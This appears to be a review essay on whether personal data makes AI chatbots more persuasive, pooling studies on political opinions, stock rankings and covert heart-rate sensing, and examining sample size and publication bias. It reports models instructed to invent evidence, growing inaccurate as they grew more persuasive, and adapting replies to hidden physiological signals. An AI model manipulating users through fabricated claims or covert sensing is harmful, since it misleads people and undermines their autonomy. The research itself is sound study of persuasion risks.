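Taking advice, relying on an AI and changing an opinion are different. This trial measured advice uptake as people's stated intention to act on advice they had asked for. Someone might follow a chatbot's suggestion for starting a difficult conversation without changing any belief. Reliance means adopting the AI's answer in a task or decision, which people may do to save effort. The political experiments measured whether people moved towards a position the AI argued for.

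The relationship chatbot was not trying to change anyone's opinion, so the lower advice uptake and the extra paperclip uses are not evidence that personalisation makes an AI worse or better at changing opinions.

### A month with and without chat history

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial with 2,028 UK adults. Participants talked to Llama 3.1 70B, an older open-weight model, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomised whether the model could access the person's earlier chats and whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy. They also altered the model's internal activity to make it behave more or less like someone seeking a friendship.

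People noticed the memory, rating how much the chatbot remembered at 83.6 out of 100 when it had access to earlier chats and 33.0 when it did not. But access did not significantly affect how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, or their emotional and social health after the month. It shifted their view of the chatbot slightly from tool towards friend (by 3.0 points) and made AI seem slightly more conscious to them (by 4.5 points).

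The chatbot's manner mattered much more than its memory. Friendship-seeking versions scored 14.5 points higher on the scale from tool to friend than versions that avoided a relationship, almost five times the effect of memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, friendship-seeking versions also seemed 13 points more personalised. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a warm manner creates an illusion of personalisation, which may be one reason real memory added so little.

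Half the participants discussed policy, but these results don't show whether memory helped the chatbot change their views on it. They do make it less likely that memory persuades people by making them like an assistant more and therefore trust its arguments. If it did, a month of daily conversations should have increased liking at least somewhat.

### Explanations that refer to a person's work and hobbies

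Yazan and colleagues tested the kind of personalisation that custom instructions make possible, in which an assistant explains things in terms of the user's work or interests. Participants read about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier, where experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. They decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

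The 407 UK participants all received the same counterarguments, but from different versions of the assistant. One version openly referred to the person's background and drew its analogies from it. Another was warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. A third combined both features, and a fourth had neither.

The plain assistant, which was neutral and not personalised, lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding only references to the person's background made it 7.1 points less persuasive, and adding only warmth made it 7.2 points less persuasive. An assistant with both was only 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a difference that could be due to chance.

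The published estimates imply that personalisation added about 4 points to a warm assistant's effect, but the rough interval of −2 to +11 includes zero, so they do not show that personalisation worked when the assistant was warm. Averaged over both tones, personalisation reduced the effect by about 1.4 points (interval −6 to +3). That range includes both a modest loss and the small gain in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' political experiments.

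Yazan and colleagues suggest that the personal references diluted the argument. They made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of personalisation and warmth were no longer significant, but this is hard to interpret because personalisation changed both length and readability. Dilution also can't explain why the same extra words did no clear harm when the assistant was warm. The researchers think personal references may have seemed out of place in an otherwise impersonal reply.

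The choice of facts matters too. Comparing flood forecasts to planning for a late frost may help a gardener understand the argument better, but it gives them no new reason to believe it. The experiment therefore tests personalised explanation more than personalised argument.

Among people who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, and neither personalisation nor warmth detectably changed this share. Personalisation did backfire when measured by people's confidence, so if the researchers had measured only one of these outcomes, their conclusion about personalisation would have depended on which one they chose.

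### Which stock to choose

Personalisation had a much clearer effect in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. They asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers had picked them so that any order was defensible. Participants talked to GPT-5.4, which argued for one of the six possible rankings, and then ranked the companies again.

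The researchers varied two things separately. Personalised style meant that the AI adapted its tone to the person's Big Five scores, using exclamation marks and emojis for an extravert, for example. Personalised context meant that it tied its arguments to the person's job, age, income, household, location and values. The evidence about the companies, the order of the arguments and the method of assigning a ranking were the same for everyone. The published totals imply these results for the four groups of 60:

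| | Plain style | Personalised style |
|---|---|---|
| **No personal context** | 27% changed their ranking | 43% changed their ranking |
| **Personal context** | 55% changed their ranking | 63% changed their ranking |

Overall, 59% of people changed their ranking when the AI used their personal context, compared with 35% when it did not (odds ratio 2.76, interval 1.62 to 4.68). Personal context also moved rankings significantly closer to the AI's. Personalised style raised the share who changed their ranking from 41% to 53%, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Style may still have some effect, since the experiment was small and people noticed the adapted style far less than the personal context.

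This is some of the best evidence that personal data can make an AI more influential, because it compares the same AI making the same case with and without that data. Both versions had the person's first ranking and their reasons for it, so the personal data had an effect beyond that of the stated reasons. The result may differ from the political ones because personal circumstances matter more to an investment. Someone five years from retirement has a reason to prefer a steady company that a 25-year-old may not have, but their ages don't affect whether a carbon tax would reduce emissions.

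But the researchers had assigned the AI's ranking in rotation, regardless of what suited each person, and the AI used people's circumstances to defend whatever ranking it had. In an invented example, it could tell a young parent that a risky company had decades to grow, or that a steady one would protect the family. Each argument is reasonable on its own, but a parent who heard only one would think their circumstances pointed to that company.

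Participants also rated how likely they would be to invest in each company, from 0 to 100, and these ratings are a reason for caution. The AI's favourite gained about 27 points relative to its least favourite whether or not the AI used personal context. The difference between the conditions was 0.2 points, with a rough interval from −9 to +10. Personal context may have swayed people who were nearly indifferent between two companies, which would change their ranking without much affecting their interest in either. Nobody invested any money, so the experiment can't show which measure better predicts what people would buy.

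### Covert readings of heart rate and pupil size

Wei and colleagues tested information that people do not knowingly give. Their 24 participants each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen, while a headset measured their heart rate and pupil size. In two conversations, the model received the person's resting averages and the variation in each measure since its last message. It also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its reply without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it had neither the signals nor these instructions.

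During the first two conversations, one with the signals and one without, participants did not know that the chatbot could receive them. They rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them, a difference of 1.42 points (interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side with the signals (interval 0.06 to 1.07).

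The 0.57-point effect would be about 9.5 points on a 100-point scale, which is more than the effect of an entire conversation without personal data in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' study. The experiment had only 24 participants, so its estimate is probably larger than the true effect.

The signals may also have contributed less than the instructions. When the chatbot had both, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% when it had neither. A chatbot that asks fewer questions and asserts more might persuade people better even if it always misread their state. Wei and colleagues did not check whether the model identified emotions correctly, and a faster heartbeat can mean interest, anger or embarrassment.

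In an earlier test of the prompts, judges saw emotional adaptation in 15% of cases when the model had the instruction but no signals, so the signals changed what it wrote. Giving the model another person's readings with the same instructions, a form of false personalisation, would better test whether accurate signals matter. If the chatbot persuaded people equally well with those readings, its advantage would not depend on sensing how they felt.

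### Resistance to a system that knows too much

People sometimes resist a message because they feel someone is trying to steer them, which psychologists call reactance. An assistant that seems to know too much about its user could provoke this reaction. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that reactance may explain the lower advice uptake after the first session, when a chatbot that already knew things about a person might have seemed intrusive. They also suggest that the feeling faded, because the survey group caught up by about 0.05 points per session, which would have halved its gap by the fifth day.

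This explanation fits the memory group poorly. Its chatbot had no information about people on the first day but had almost the same disadvantage, and the gap did not grow as the chatbot learned more. The researchers did not measure reactance directly. The closest measures were how creepy people found the chatbot and whether they regretted sharing information with it. Neither differed significantly between the groups, but both were taken after the last session, and any discomfort on the first day could have disappeared by then. Both personalised groups ended the trial slightly less convinced than the others that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable, so some reluctance may have lasted.

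Reactance could also explain why Yazan and colleagues' neutral assistant became less persuasive when it openly referred to people's backgrounds. The personalization would have been more obvious there than in the relationship trial, where the chatbots had instructions to be subtle. But the experiment did not measure whether people felt steered, and the references may instead have diluted the argument, which would explain the result equally well.

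In the stock experiment, people noticed the personalisation and were still persuaded. Those whose AI used personal context rated its recommendations as much more tailored to them (5.6 against 3.4 out of 7) and felt more influenced by it (5.2 against 4.5), but they did not trust it less or judge its advice less correct. Rahman and colleagues conclude that people can recognise influence without resisting it. Their AI may have provoked unusually little resistance, though, because it regularly reminded people that the decision was theirs and never asked them to change their ranking, whereas a salesperson's assistant might apply more pressure.

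Wei and colleagues told their participants about the sensing before the third conversation. Persuasiveness ratings then fell by an estimated 1.6 points, and the advantage of the chatbot with signals shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. The lower ratings could also reflect tiredness or boredom, because everyone learned about the sensing at the same point. There was no corresponding change in how far opinions moved. People may find it hard to resist an adaptation they know about but cannot notice. One participant said that even after hearing about the sensing, they "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

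There is little evidence on whether reactance fades with use. The only direct sign that it does is the survey group's recovery, but that test was exploratory and only just reached significance (P = 0.046). In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, people whose chatbot obviously remembered them liked it as much as other participants liked theirs, so any initial resistance was too weak or too brief to affect their ratings over the month.

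## Personal data compared with other sources of AI persuasiveness

A small gain from personalisation is easier to judge when compared with other influences on an AI's persuasiveness, such as its size, training and instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied all of these in three experiments on UK adults, published in *Science* in December 2025. Instructing the AI to use facts added more than five times as much to its persuasive effect as giving it personal data did.

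The researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people between December 2024 and May 2025, with many people taking part in more than one experiment. Each conversation was with one of 19 language models and lasted nine minutes on average. The models ranged from a tiny version of Qwen, a Chinese open model, to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which newer models have since overtaken. The conversations covered 707 positions on subjects from rail investment to the citizenship of people who join terrorist groups.

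### Three ways of using personal data

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned which conversations would use personal data, and tested three ways of using it. The simplest was to put it in the prompt. In the first experiment, the prompt included the person's initial rating and written reasons, with an instruction to tailor replies to them. In the later experiments, it also included nine facts about the person: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their view and how important they found the issue.

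The second way was fine-tuning, which adjusts a model so that its replies resemble a set of examples. The researchers used 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment and attached personal data to about half of them. A model trained on these examples could in principle learn how successful arguments varied with the person.

The third way used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In about half of the conversations, the reward model was given the person's rating, reasons and nine further facts. This comes close to the ideal of picking the message that works best on each person, though the predictions could be wrong.

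The table shows how much personal data added to persuasiveness in each case. "Open models" are those the researchers trained for conversation themselves, and "released chatbots" are those their developers had already trained for it.

| Experiment | Models | Use of personal data | Gain (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first conversation | Open models | Prompt | 0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
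| 1, first conversation | Released chatbots | Prompt | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
| 1, second conversation | GPT-4o | Prompt | 0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| 2 | Open models | Prompt | 0.25 | −0.43 to 0.93 |
| 2 | Open models | Fine-tuning | 0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| 2 | Open models | Reward model | 0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| 2 | Open models | Fine-tuning and reward model | 0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| 2 | Released chatbots | Prompt | −0.20 | −1.55 to 1.16 |
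| 2 | Released chatbots | Reward model | 0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| 3 | Released chatbots | Prompt | 0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |
| 3 | Released chatbots | Reward model | 0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

The average, weighted by precision, is 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64). All eleven estimates are below 1 point, but several intervals reach it, so one of the methods could have a true gain of about 1.5 points. There is little sign of this, because the estimates vary no more than would be expected by chance if the true gain were 0.43 points in every row.

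The nine further facts made no visible difference. Combining the rows gives a gain of 0.36 points in the first experiment, where the AI had only the person's rating and reasons, and 0.49 points in the later ones. The rough interval for the difference is −0.3 to +0.5 points. The models also differed between the experiments, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra facts.

In a draft from July 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues presented these results as "contrary to popular concerns" about personalisation. In the published article, they dropped that phrase and concluded that personalisation does make AI more persuasive but that other factors probably matter more. The estimate was the same in both versions. They also take the small gain as support for theories in which people respond to the same message in much the same way. However, the gain would also be small if people responded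 very differently but the models could not tell from a short profile which argument to use.

### Larger gains from other changes

The table compares the personalisation gain with the effects of other changes in the same experiments.

| Change | Gain (pp) | Multiple of the personalisation gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adding personal data | 0.43 | 1 |
| Training the model with ten times as much computation | 1.59 | 3.7 |
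| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 5.3 |
| Using a reward model with open models | 2.32 | 5.4 |
| Using a conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 | 6.8 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 8.1 |
| Using a conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 | 8.4 |

An average conversation moved people 9.4 points, so the personalisation gain is about 5% of the total effect. A campaign that already has personal data might still use it, because adding it to a prompt costs almost nothing, though adding an instruction to use facts costs even less.

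The 3.50-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o comes from post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed, and nothing suggests it was trying to make the model more persuasive. An ordinary update to a chatbot can therefore change its persuasiveness much more than giving it a user's profile does, but a campaign couldn't learn from this result how to produce such a gain.

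The benefit of scale is less certain for the most advanced models. Among the open models, which all had the same post-training, ten times the computation added 1.83 points. Among the released chatbots, it added 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Differences in post-training may have hidden the effect of size, since the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both thought to be larger.

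A reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This gain depended on a version of GPT-4o choosing the replies. Fine-tuning Llama itself raised its effect only to 6.7 points, although Hackenburg said in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". With released chatbots, the reward model added only 0.63 points, not much more than personal data.

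Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured the value of conversation by having some participants talk with an AI and others read a 200-word message from it. With GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation was 52% more persuasive. With GPT-4o, they report that a conversation was 41% more persuasive, but they also report that the message moved people 6.1 points and conversation added 2.94, which implies 48%.

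This fits poorly with Argyle and colleagues' experiments, which found no significant advantage for conversation. In the conspiracy experiments, a dialogue was only about 27% more persuasive than a single tailored message. Some of these differences may come from length, since a nine-minute conversation can contain far more than 200 words, and people may be responding more to the extra material than to the exchange. Conversation also lets the AI answer people's own objections, so part of its advantage may come from knowing the target.

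Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated what a persuader could achieve by combining the best model, instructions, training and use of personal data. They used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive. These moved people 15.9 points on average, or 26.1 points if they had initially disagreed. If personal data added its usual 0.43 points, it accounted for less than a tenth of these conversations' 6.5-point advantage over the average one.

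### How much depends on the number of facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think that much of this variation comes from information density (the number of fact-checkable claims). For example, "Rail fares rose by 5% last year" would count as a claim, but "everyone deserves better trains" would not. GPT-4o counted 466,769 claims in the conversations. In a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

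The researchers randomly assigned the AI one of eight strategies, including storytelling, moral reframing and the use of facts. Strategies that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive (r = 0.77, interval 0.09 to 0.99). On average, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. Personal data added 0.43 points, about the same as the increase associated with one or two extra claims (0.43 / 0.30 = 1.4).

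Because the researchers assigned the strategies at random, we can be confident that the instruction to use facts made the AI more persuasive. But they did not randomise the number of claims. The researchers also told the model, in the same instruction, to choose information that would be new to the person, explain abstract ideas with analogies, answer common misconceptions and build a logical case. Any of these could have helped, whether or not the AI made more claims.

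The results for the reward model also suggest that persuasiveness depends on more than the number of claims. With open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which should have raised the effect by about 0.35 points at the usual rate. The actual gain was 2.32 points, so the reward model must have selected replies that were more persuasive for other reasons, such as better evidence or clearer writing.

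Costello and colleagues provide the best evidence that facts themselves matter. In their conspiracy dialogues, an AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning had about a third of the usual effect. But many facts may not be necessary. When they told the AI to be brief, it wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. At 0.30 points per claim, the effect would have been about 2.6 points smaller. Instead, it was an estimated 2.7 points larger, with an interval from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger.

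The AI may have used its best evidence first, which would explain why leaving out the rest did little harm. It had also read each person's reasons for believing the theory, and claims that answer those reasons may persuade better than claims aimed at a general audience. If so, the number of claims is a poor measure of how much personal information helps.

Telling a model to use facts doesn't make every model more persuasive either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction in an experiment on immigration and the minimum wage, and found no clear difference across four models. On immigration, for example, the AI increased the share of people who supported its position by 19.6 percentage points with the instruction and 21.0 points without it. When the two issues were combined, the instruction reduced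 GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points but hardly changed Claude Sonnet 4's (18.5 to 19.2).

Telling newer models to use facts may increase their persuasiveness less, because they already use many. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot with the same persuasion prompt as in the UK experiments made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in those experiments. This was not a controlled comparison, and already using many facts would not explain why the instruction made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. Still, the 2.29-point gain from this instruction may not apply to current models.

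### Less accurate information

The models were often less accurate when they were more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate every claim from 0 to 100, and counted claims rated above 50 as accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use facts. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56%.

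The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version. In the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, the AI made 22.5 claims on average and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations.

False claims do not seem to explain why these conversations worked better. In one test, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to invent evidence whenever that would persuade better than the truth. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the AI was not significantly more persuasive (the estimate was 0.7 points lower). With such a small increase in false claims, the test could easily have missed an effect. But after accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers also found no sign that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive.

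A model asked for a lot of evidence may run out of reliable facts and start including doubtful claims, which is still bad for the people who believe them. In a later study with UK participants, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

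### Competing with expert persuaders

That study, first released in June 2026, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The persuaders and the people they tried to persuade were strangers. AI beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best debaters could win £1,000. AI also beat the top performers from a persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers by 5.6 points.

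Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then invited the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had persuaded people, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

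The researchers also tested an AI limited to roughly human message length and reply speed. The limits cut its messages from 294 words to an average of 55 and slowed its replies from less than a second to about 92 seconds, similar to the debaters. The estimated difference in persuasiveness between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was zero, with an interval of about 1.7 points either way. The restrictions lowered the AI's effect by 4.2 points, about ten times what personal data had added in the earlier experiments.

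The restricted AI also made about 25 fewer claims per conversation, a loss of 0.17 points for each claim dropped. That is about half the rate in the earlier study, perhaps because additional claims matter less when there are already many. At this rate, the personalisation gain would equal the effect of two or three claims.

The restrictions affected speed and length as well as claims, so they do not show which of these matters most. People's ratings suggest that information was important. Their ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, compared with 6 or 7 points for feeling understood and enjoying the conversation. The number of claims also predicted most of the variation in persuasiveness among the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders (R² = 0.89). After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found a difference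 of only 0.9 points between humans and unrestricted AI, which could be due to chance. However, groups that made more claims may also have been better at choosing and explaining them.

AI's lead was significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups the researchers examined. A fact-based approach can evidently work on many kinds of people, which may leave less for personal data to add. But the AI could adapt to what people wrote, so the same facts might not have worked on everyone.

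When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points. In the earlier UK study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

### Arguing back less against an AI

People may also be easier to persuade when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their opinions more.

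Tomaino and Jung found in pilot studies that people consider AI hard to persuade, often because they think it has no real opinions or has a fixed position. People may therefore see no point in arguing with it. If this is right, an AI can gain an advantage without personal data or better arguments.

The evidence on how such labels affect persuasion is mixed, though. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, people changed their beliefs more when they thought they were talking to a human. Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels "AI" and "expert". The results may depend on the subject, since people may care less about defending their views on when to exercise than their views on a pandemic.

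Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did not tell people whether their partner was human or AI, so labelling cannot explain why AI was more persuasive than the debaters. They suggest that AI's long, rapid messages may also have given people less chance to think of counterarguments. Opinions formed with less thought usually fade faster, but AI's effects lasted at least as well as those of the human persuaders, which is some evidence against this explanation.

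### Limits of the comparison

In the *Science* experiments, the AI had only a rating, a written explanation and at most nine survey answers from each person. It had no record of what people had read, bought or told a chatbot over several months, and no measure of their personality. The estimate of 0.43 points therefore applies to the kind of profile a short survey produces.

The generic AI could also learn people's reasons during the conversation, so the estimate probably understates how much knowing those reasons helps. The 0.43 points are also an average over all eight strategies, so they don't show whether personal data helped more with some strategies than others. For example, an AI that uses evidence could directly answer someone's objection to a tax, while an AI that has to tell stories may have little use for it. The participants were paid volunteers, but weighting the analysis of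 model size to match the UK population by age, sex and education hardly changed its results.

The ranking of the different changes may not apply to behaviour. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that telling the AI to use facts about the issue changed people's support for a petition more than other instructions did. But this instruction was only about as good as the others at getting people to sign in the first experiment, and it was the worst at doing so in the second. How much people said they had learned predicted changes in attitude (r = 0.85) but not in behaviour (r = −0.16).

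Facts may still affect behaviour if they concern the action itself. In a fundraising experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. People who talked to it gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group, while professional canvassers raised an extra 7 pence. The researchers did not test whether personal data would increase donations further.

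## Why the experiments disagree

Researchers still summarise these experiments in opposite ways. In October 2026 Dalmiere and colleagues described a consensus on the "decisive role" of personalisation in AI persuasion. A month later Wei and colleagues contrasted a few positive results with large studies in which microtargeting added little to a strong generic prompt.

The table lists the main studies from smallest to largest. Each gain is in the study's own units, with a 95% interval where one is available. "Not measured" means the study had no generic version to compare with.

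| Study | What the AI knew | Compared with | People | Outcome | Personalisation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate, pupil size | Same AI without signals | 24 | Opinion, 7-point scale | +0.57 (0.06 to 1.07) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Job, age, income, values | Same AI without them | 240 | Changed ranking of stocks | +24 pp (about 12 to 36) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Demographics, values, views | Same AI without them | 266 | Size of opinion change, 5-point scale | +0.06 (−0.3 to 0.4) |
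| Matz, Teeny and colleagues, Study 4 | One personality trait | Generic ad | 297 | Hypothetical spending | +$58 for a trip; not significant for trainers |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Same AI without them | 300 | Odds of agreeing more | +49% (−3 to +128) |
| Yazan and colleagues | Work and hobbies | Same AI without them | 407 | Loss of confidence in experts, 0–100 | −1.4 pp (−6 to 3) |
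| Reddit experiment | Five guessed attributes | AI without a profile | 478 posts | Deltas | +1.2 pp (−7 to 10) |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic post | 658 and 642 | Share of a ten-cent bonus | Not significant, then +2.6 pp |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Ads with a worse fit | Up to 804 | Rated persuasiveness | Not measured |
| Xi and colleagues | Demographics and beliefs | Same AI without them | 813 | Attitude, 7-point scale | +0.19 (0.02 to 0.37) |
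| Akbulut and colleagues | Survey, or memory of chats | Same AI without either | 992 | Intention to take advice, 7-point scale | −0.39 and −0.34 after one session |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Stated reasons | Chat on another subject | 2,094 | Belief in a conspiracy | Not measured |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | Political preferences and reasons | AI told not to adapt | 2,118 | Choice of candidate | +3.4 pp (−3.6 to 10.3) |
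| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics | Generic message | 3,681 | Opinion | Not significant |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine facts | Generic message | 8,587 | Opinion, 0–100 | −1.4 pp (−3.6 to 0.8) |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Opinion, reasons, up to nine facts | Same AI without them | 42,357 | Opinion, 0–100 | +0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64) |

Five studies with fewer than 1,000 people each found a significant gain from knowing the target, though three of them found it in only some of their tests. Three mid-sized studies tested for a gain, and none found one on the outcome listed. The largest study found a clear gain of less than half a point.

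The results on opinions are more compatible than the researchers' conclusions. When every scale is converted to 100 points, Xi and colleagues' interval runs from 0.3 to 6.2 points and Hackenburg and Margetts' from −3.6 to 0.8. A true gain of 0.43 points fits both, although one team reported that personalisation worked and the other that it did not. Wei and colleagues' interval, from about 1 to 18 points, narrowly excludes it. The stock rankings are an exception, because a gain of 24 percentage points among 240 people is very unlikely to be due to chance.

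### How many people an experiment needs

The number of people needed depends on the size of the gain and on how much opinions vary for other reasons. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where δ is the true gain and σ is the residual standard deviation, the spread in final opinions that remains after accounting for people's initial opinions. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of passing it.

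Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published standard errors from which σ can be calculated. Their largest comparison used about 25,650 conversations, roughly half of them with personal data, and had a standard error of 0.20 points. This implies a σ of 0.20 × √25,650 / 2, or about 16 points. Their other ten comparisons imply values between 15 and 18. With σ = 16 and δ = 0.43, the formula gives about 21,700 people per group.

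Only this study comes close to that size. Its eleven comparisons together contain about 91,800 conversations, since many people had more than one. Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment is the next largest, but it could reliably detect only gains of about 3 points or more, partly because just 16% of its participants read a generic message.

Researchers need far fewer participants if they also ask for people's opinions beforehand. If they compared only final opinions, with a standard deviation of 25 points, they would need about 53,000 people per group to detect the same gain.

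Even in a large sample, a small bias could produce a gain this small. Between 2% and 4% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a condition, and the dropout rate differed somewhat between conditions. When the researchers assumed that none of these people had changed their minds, the gain was 0.41 points instead of 0.43, so dropouts do not explain the gain.

### Why small studies exaggerate

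Suppose the true gain from personalisation is 0.43 points and many teams run experiments with 500 people per group. The standard error is about 1 point, so an estimate has to be at least about 2 points in either direction to be significant. Only about 7% of the experiments would produce a significant result. Among those, the positive results would average 2.4 points, more than five times the true gain, and about one in eight results would be negative, wrongly implying that personalisation makes messages less persuasive.

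Although nobody in this example made a mistake, looking only at the results that pass the threshold exaggerates the gain, because a small study can pass only if it overestimates the gain.

The same exaggeration appears on a smaller scale in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' data. The four significant estimates, out of eleven, average 0.8 points, almost twice the overall gain. Most of these comparisons involved thousands of conversations, so even experiments that are large by the standards of psychology can exaggerate an effect of this size.

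This is a reason to expect the gains in Xi and colleagues' experiment and the second donation study to shrink if someone repeats those studies with more people, but it does not show that the gains are zero.

### Missing studies

Exaggeration distorts a whole field when researchers or journals leave out results that aren't statistically significant. *Meta-analyses of positive psychology interventions* describes this problem in research on exercises meant to make people happier. Journals are much more likely to publish significant results, so the small studies they publish tend to have large effects, and reviewers who pool them overestimate the benefit.

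Reviewers can check for this bias with Egger's test, which looks at whether smaller studies report larger effects, or with the trim-and-fill method, which estimates how many studies are missing, adds imaginary ones and recalculates the average. Both are weak when there are few studies, and they can give different results. In *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity*, a review of only about ten studies, Egger's test showed signs of bias in the comparison between tailored and general messages (P = 0.02), but trim-and-fill hardly changed the estimate.

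There is much more evidence on matching messages to motives, and it is also mixed. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found no overall difference between published articles and unpublished dissertations, where missing null results might turn up. Effects were only very slightly larger in smaller samples. However, many results were only just significant in experiments that showed two messages to two kinds of people and tested whether each message worked better on the people it was meant for. Researchers usually judge matching by this test, so they have the most reason to want it to succeed. If the effects were real and the samples large enough, more of these results should have been clearly significant.

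Yeo and colleagues found no evidence of publication bias across 114 effect sizes in advertising, according to MediaCat's *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*. Perla and colleagues, however, found serious flaws throughout the research on personality targeting. The reported accuracy of personality predictions depended more on how rigorous a study was than on its data or type of model.

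For language models, the question is still open. Hölbling and colleagues included only one study that personalised its messages, the GPT-4 debates by Salvi and colleagues. They searched for studies up to May 2025 and accepted only those comparing AI with human persuaders. This rule excludes most experiments that can measure the gain from personalisation, because those compare the same AI with and without it. Egger's test again suggested bias (P = 0.018) while trim-and-fill added no studies, but both results concern AI's advantage over humans. No later meta-analysis appears to have pooled the gains from personalisation.

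Journals have been willing to publish null results on this subject. Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment and Argyle and colleagues' both appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. But those studies were large, and a null result from 200 people is much easier to leave unpublished.

### The message on the other side of the comparison

In Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues' meta-analysis, matching a message to people's motives had an average effect of r = 0.30 when the comparison message conflicted with those motives and 0.17 when it was generic. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, those effects would be about 16 and 9 points. The researchers treat the difference as preliminary because it comes from comparing separate studies.

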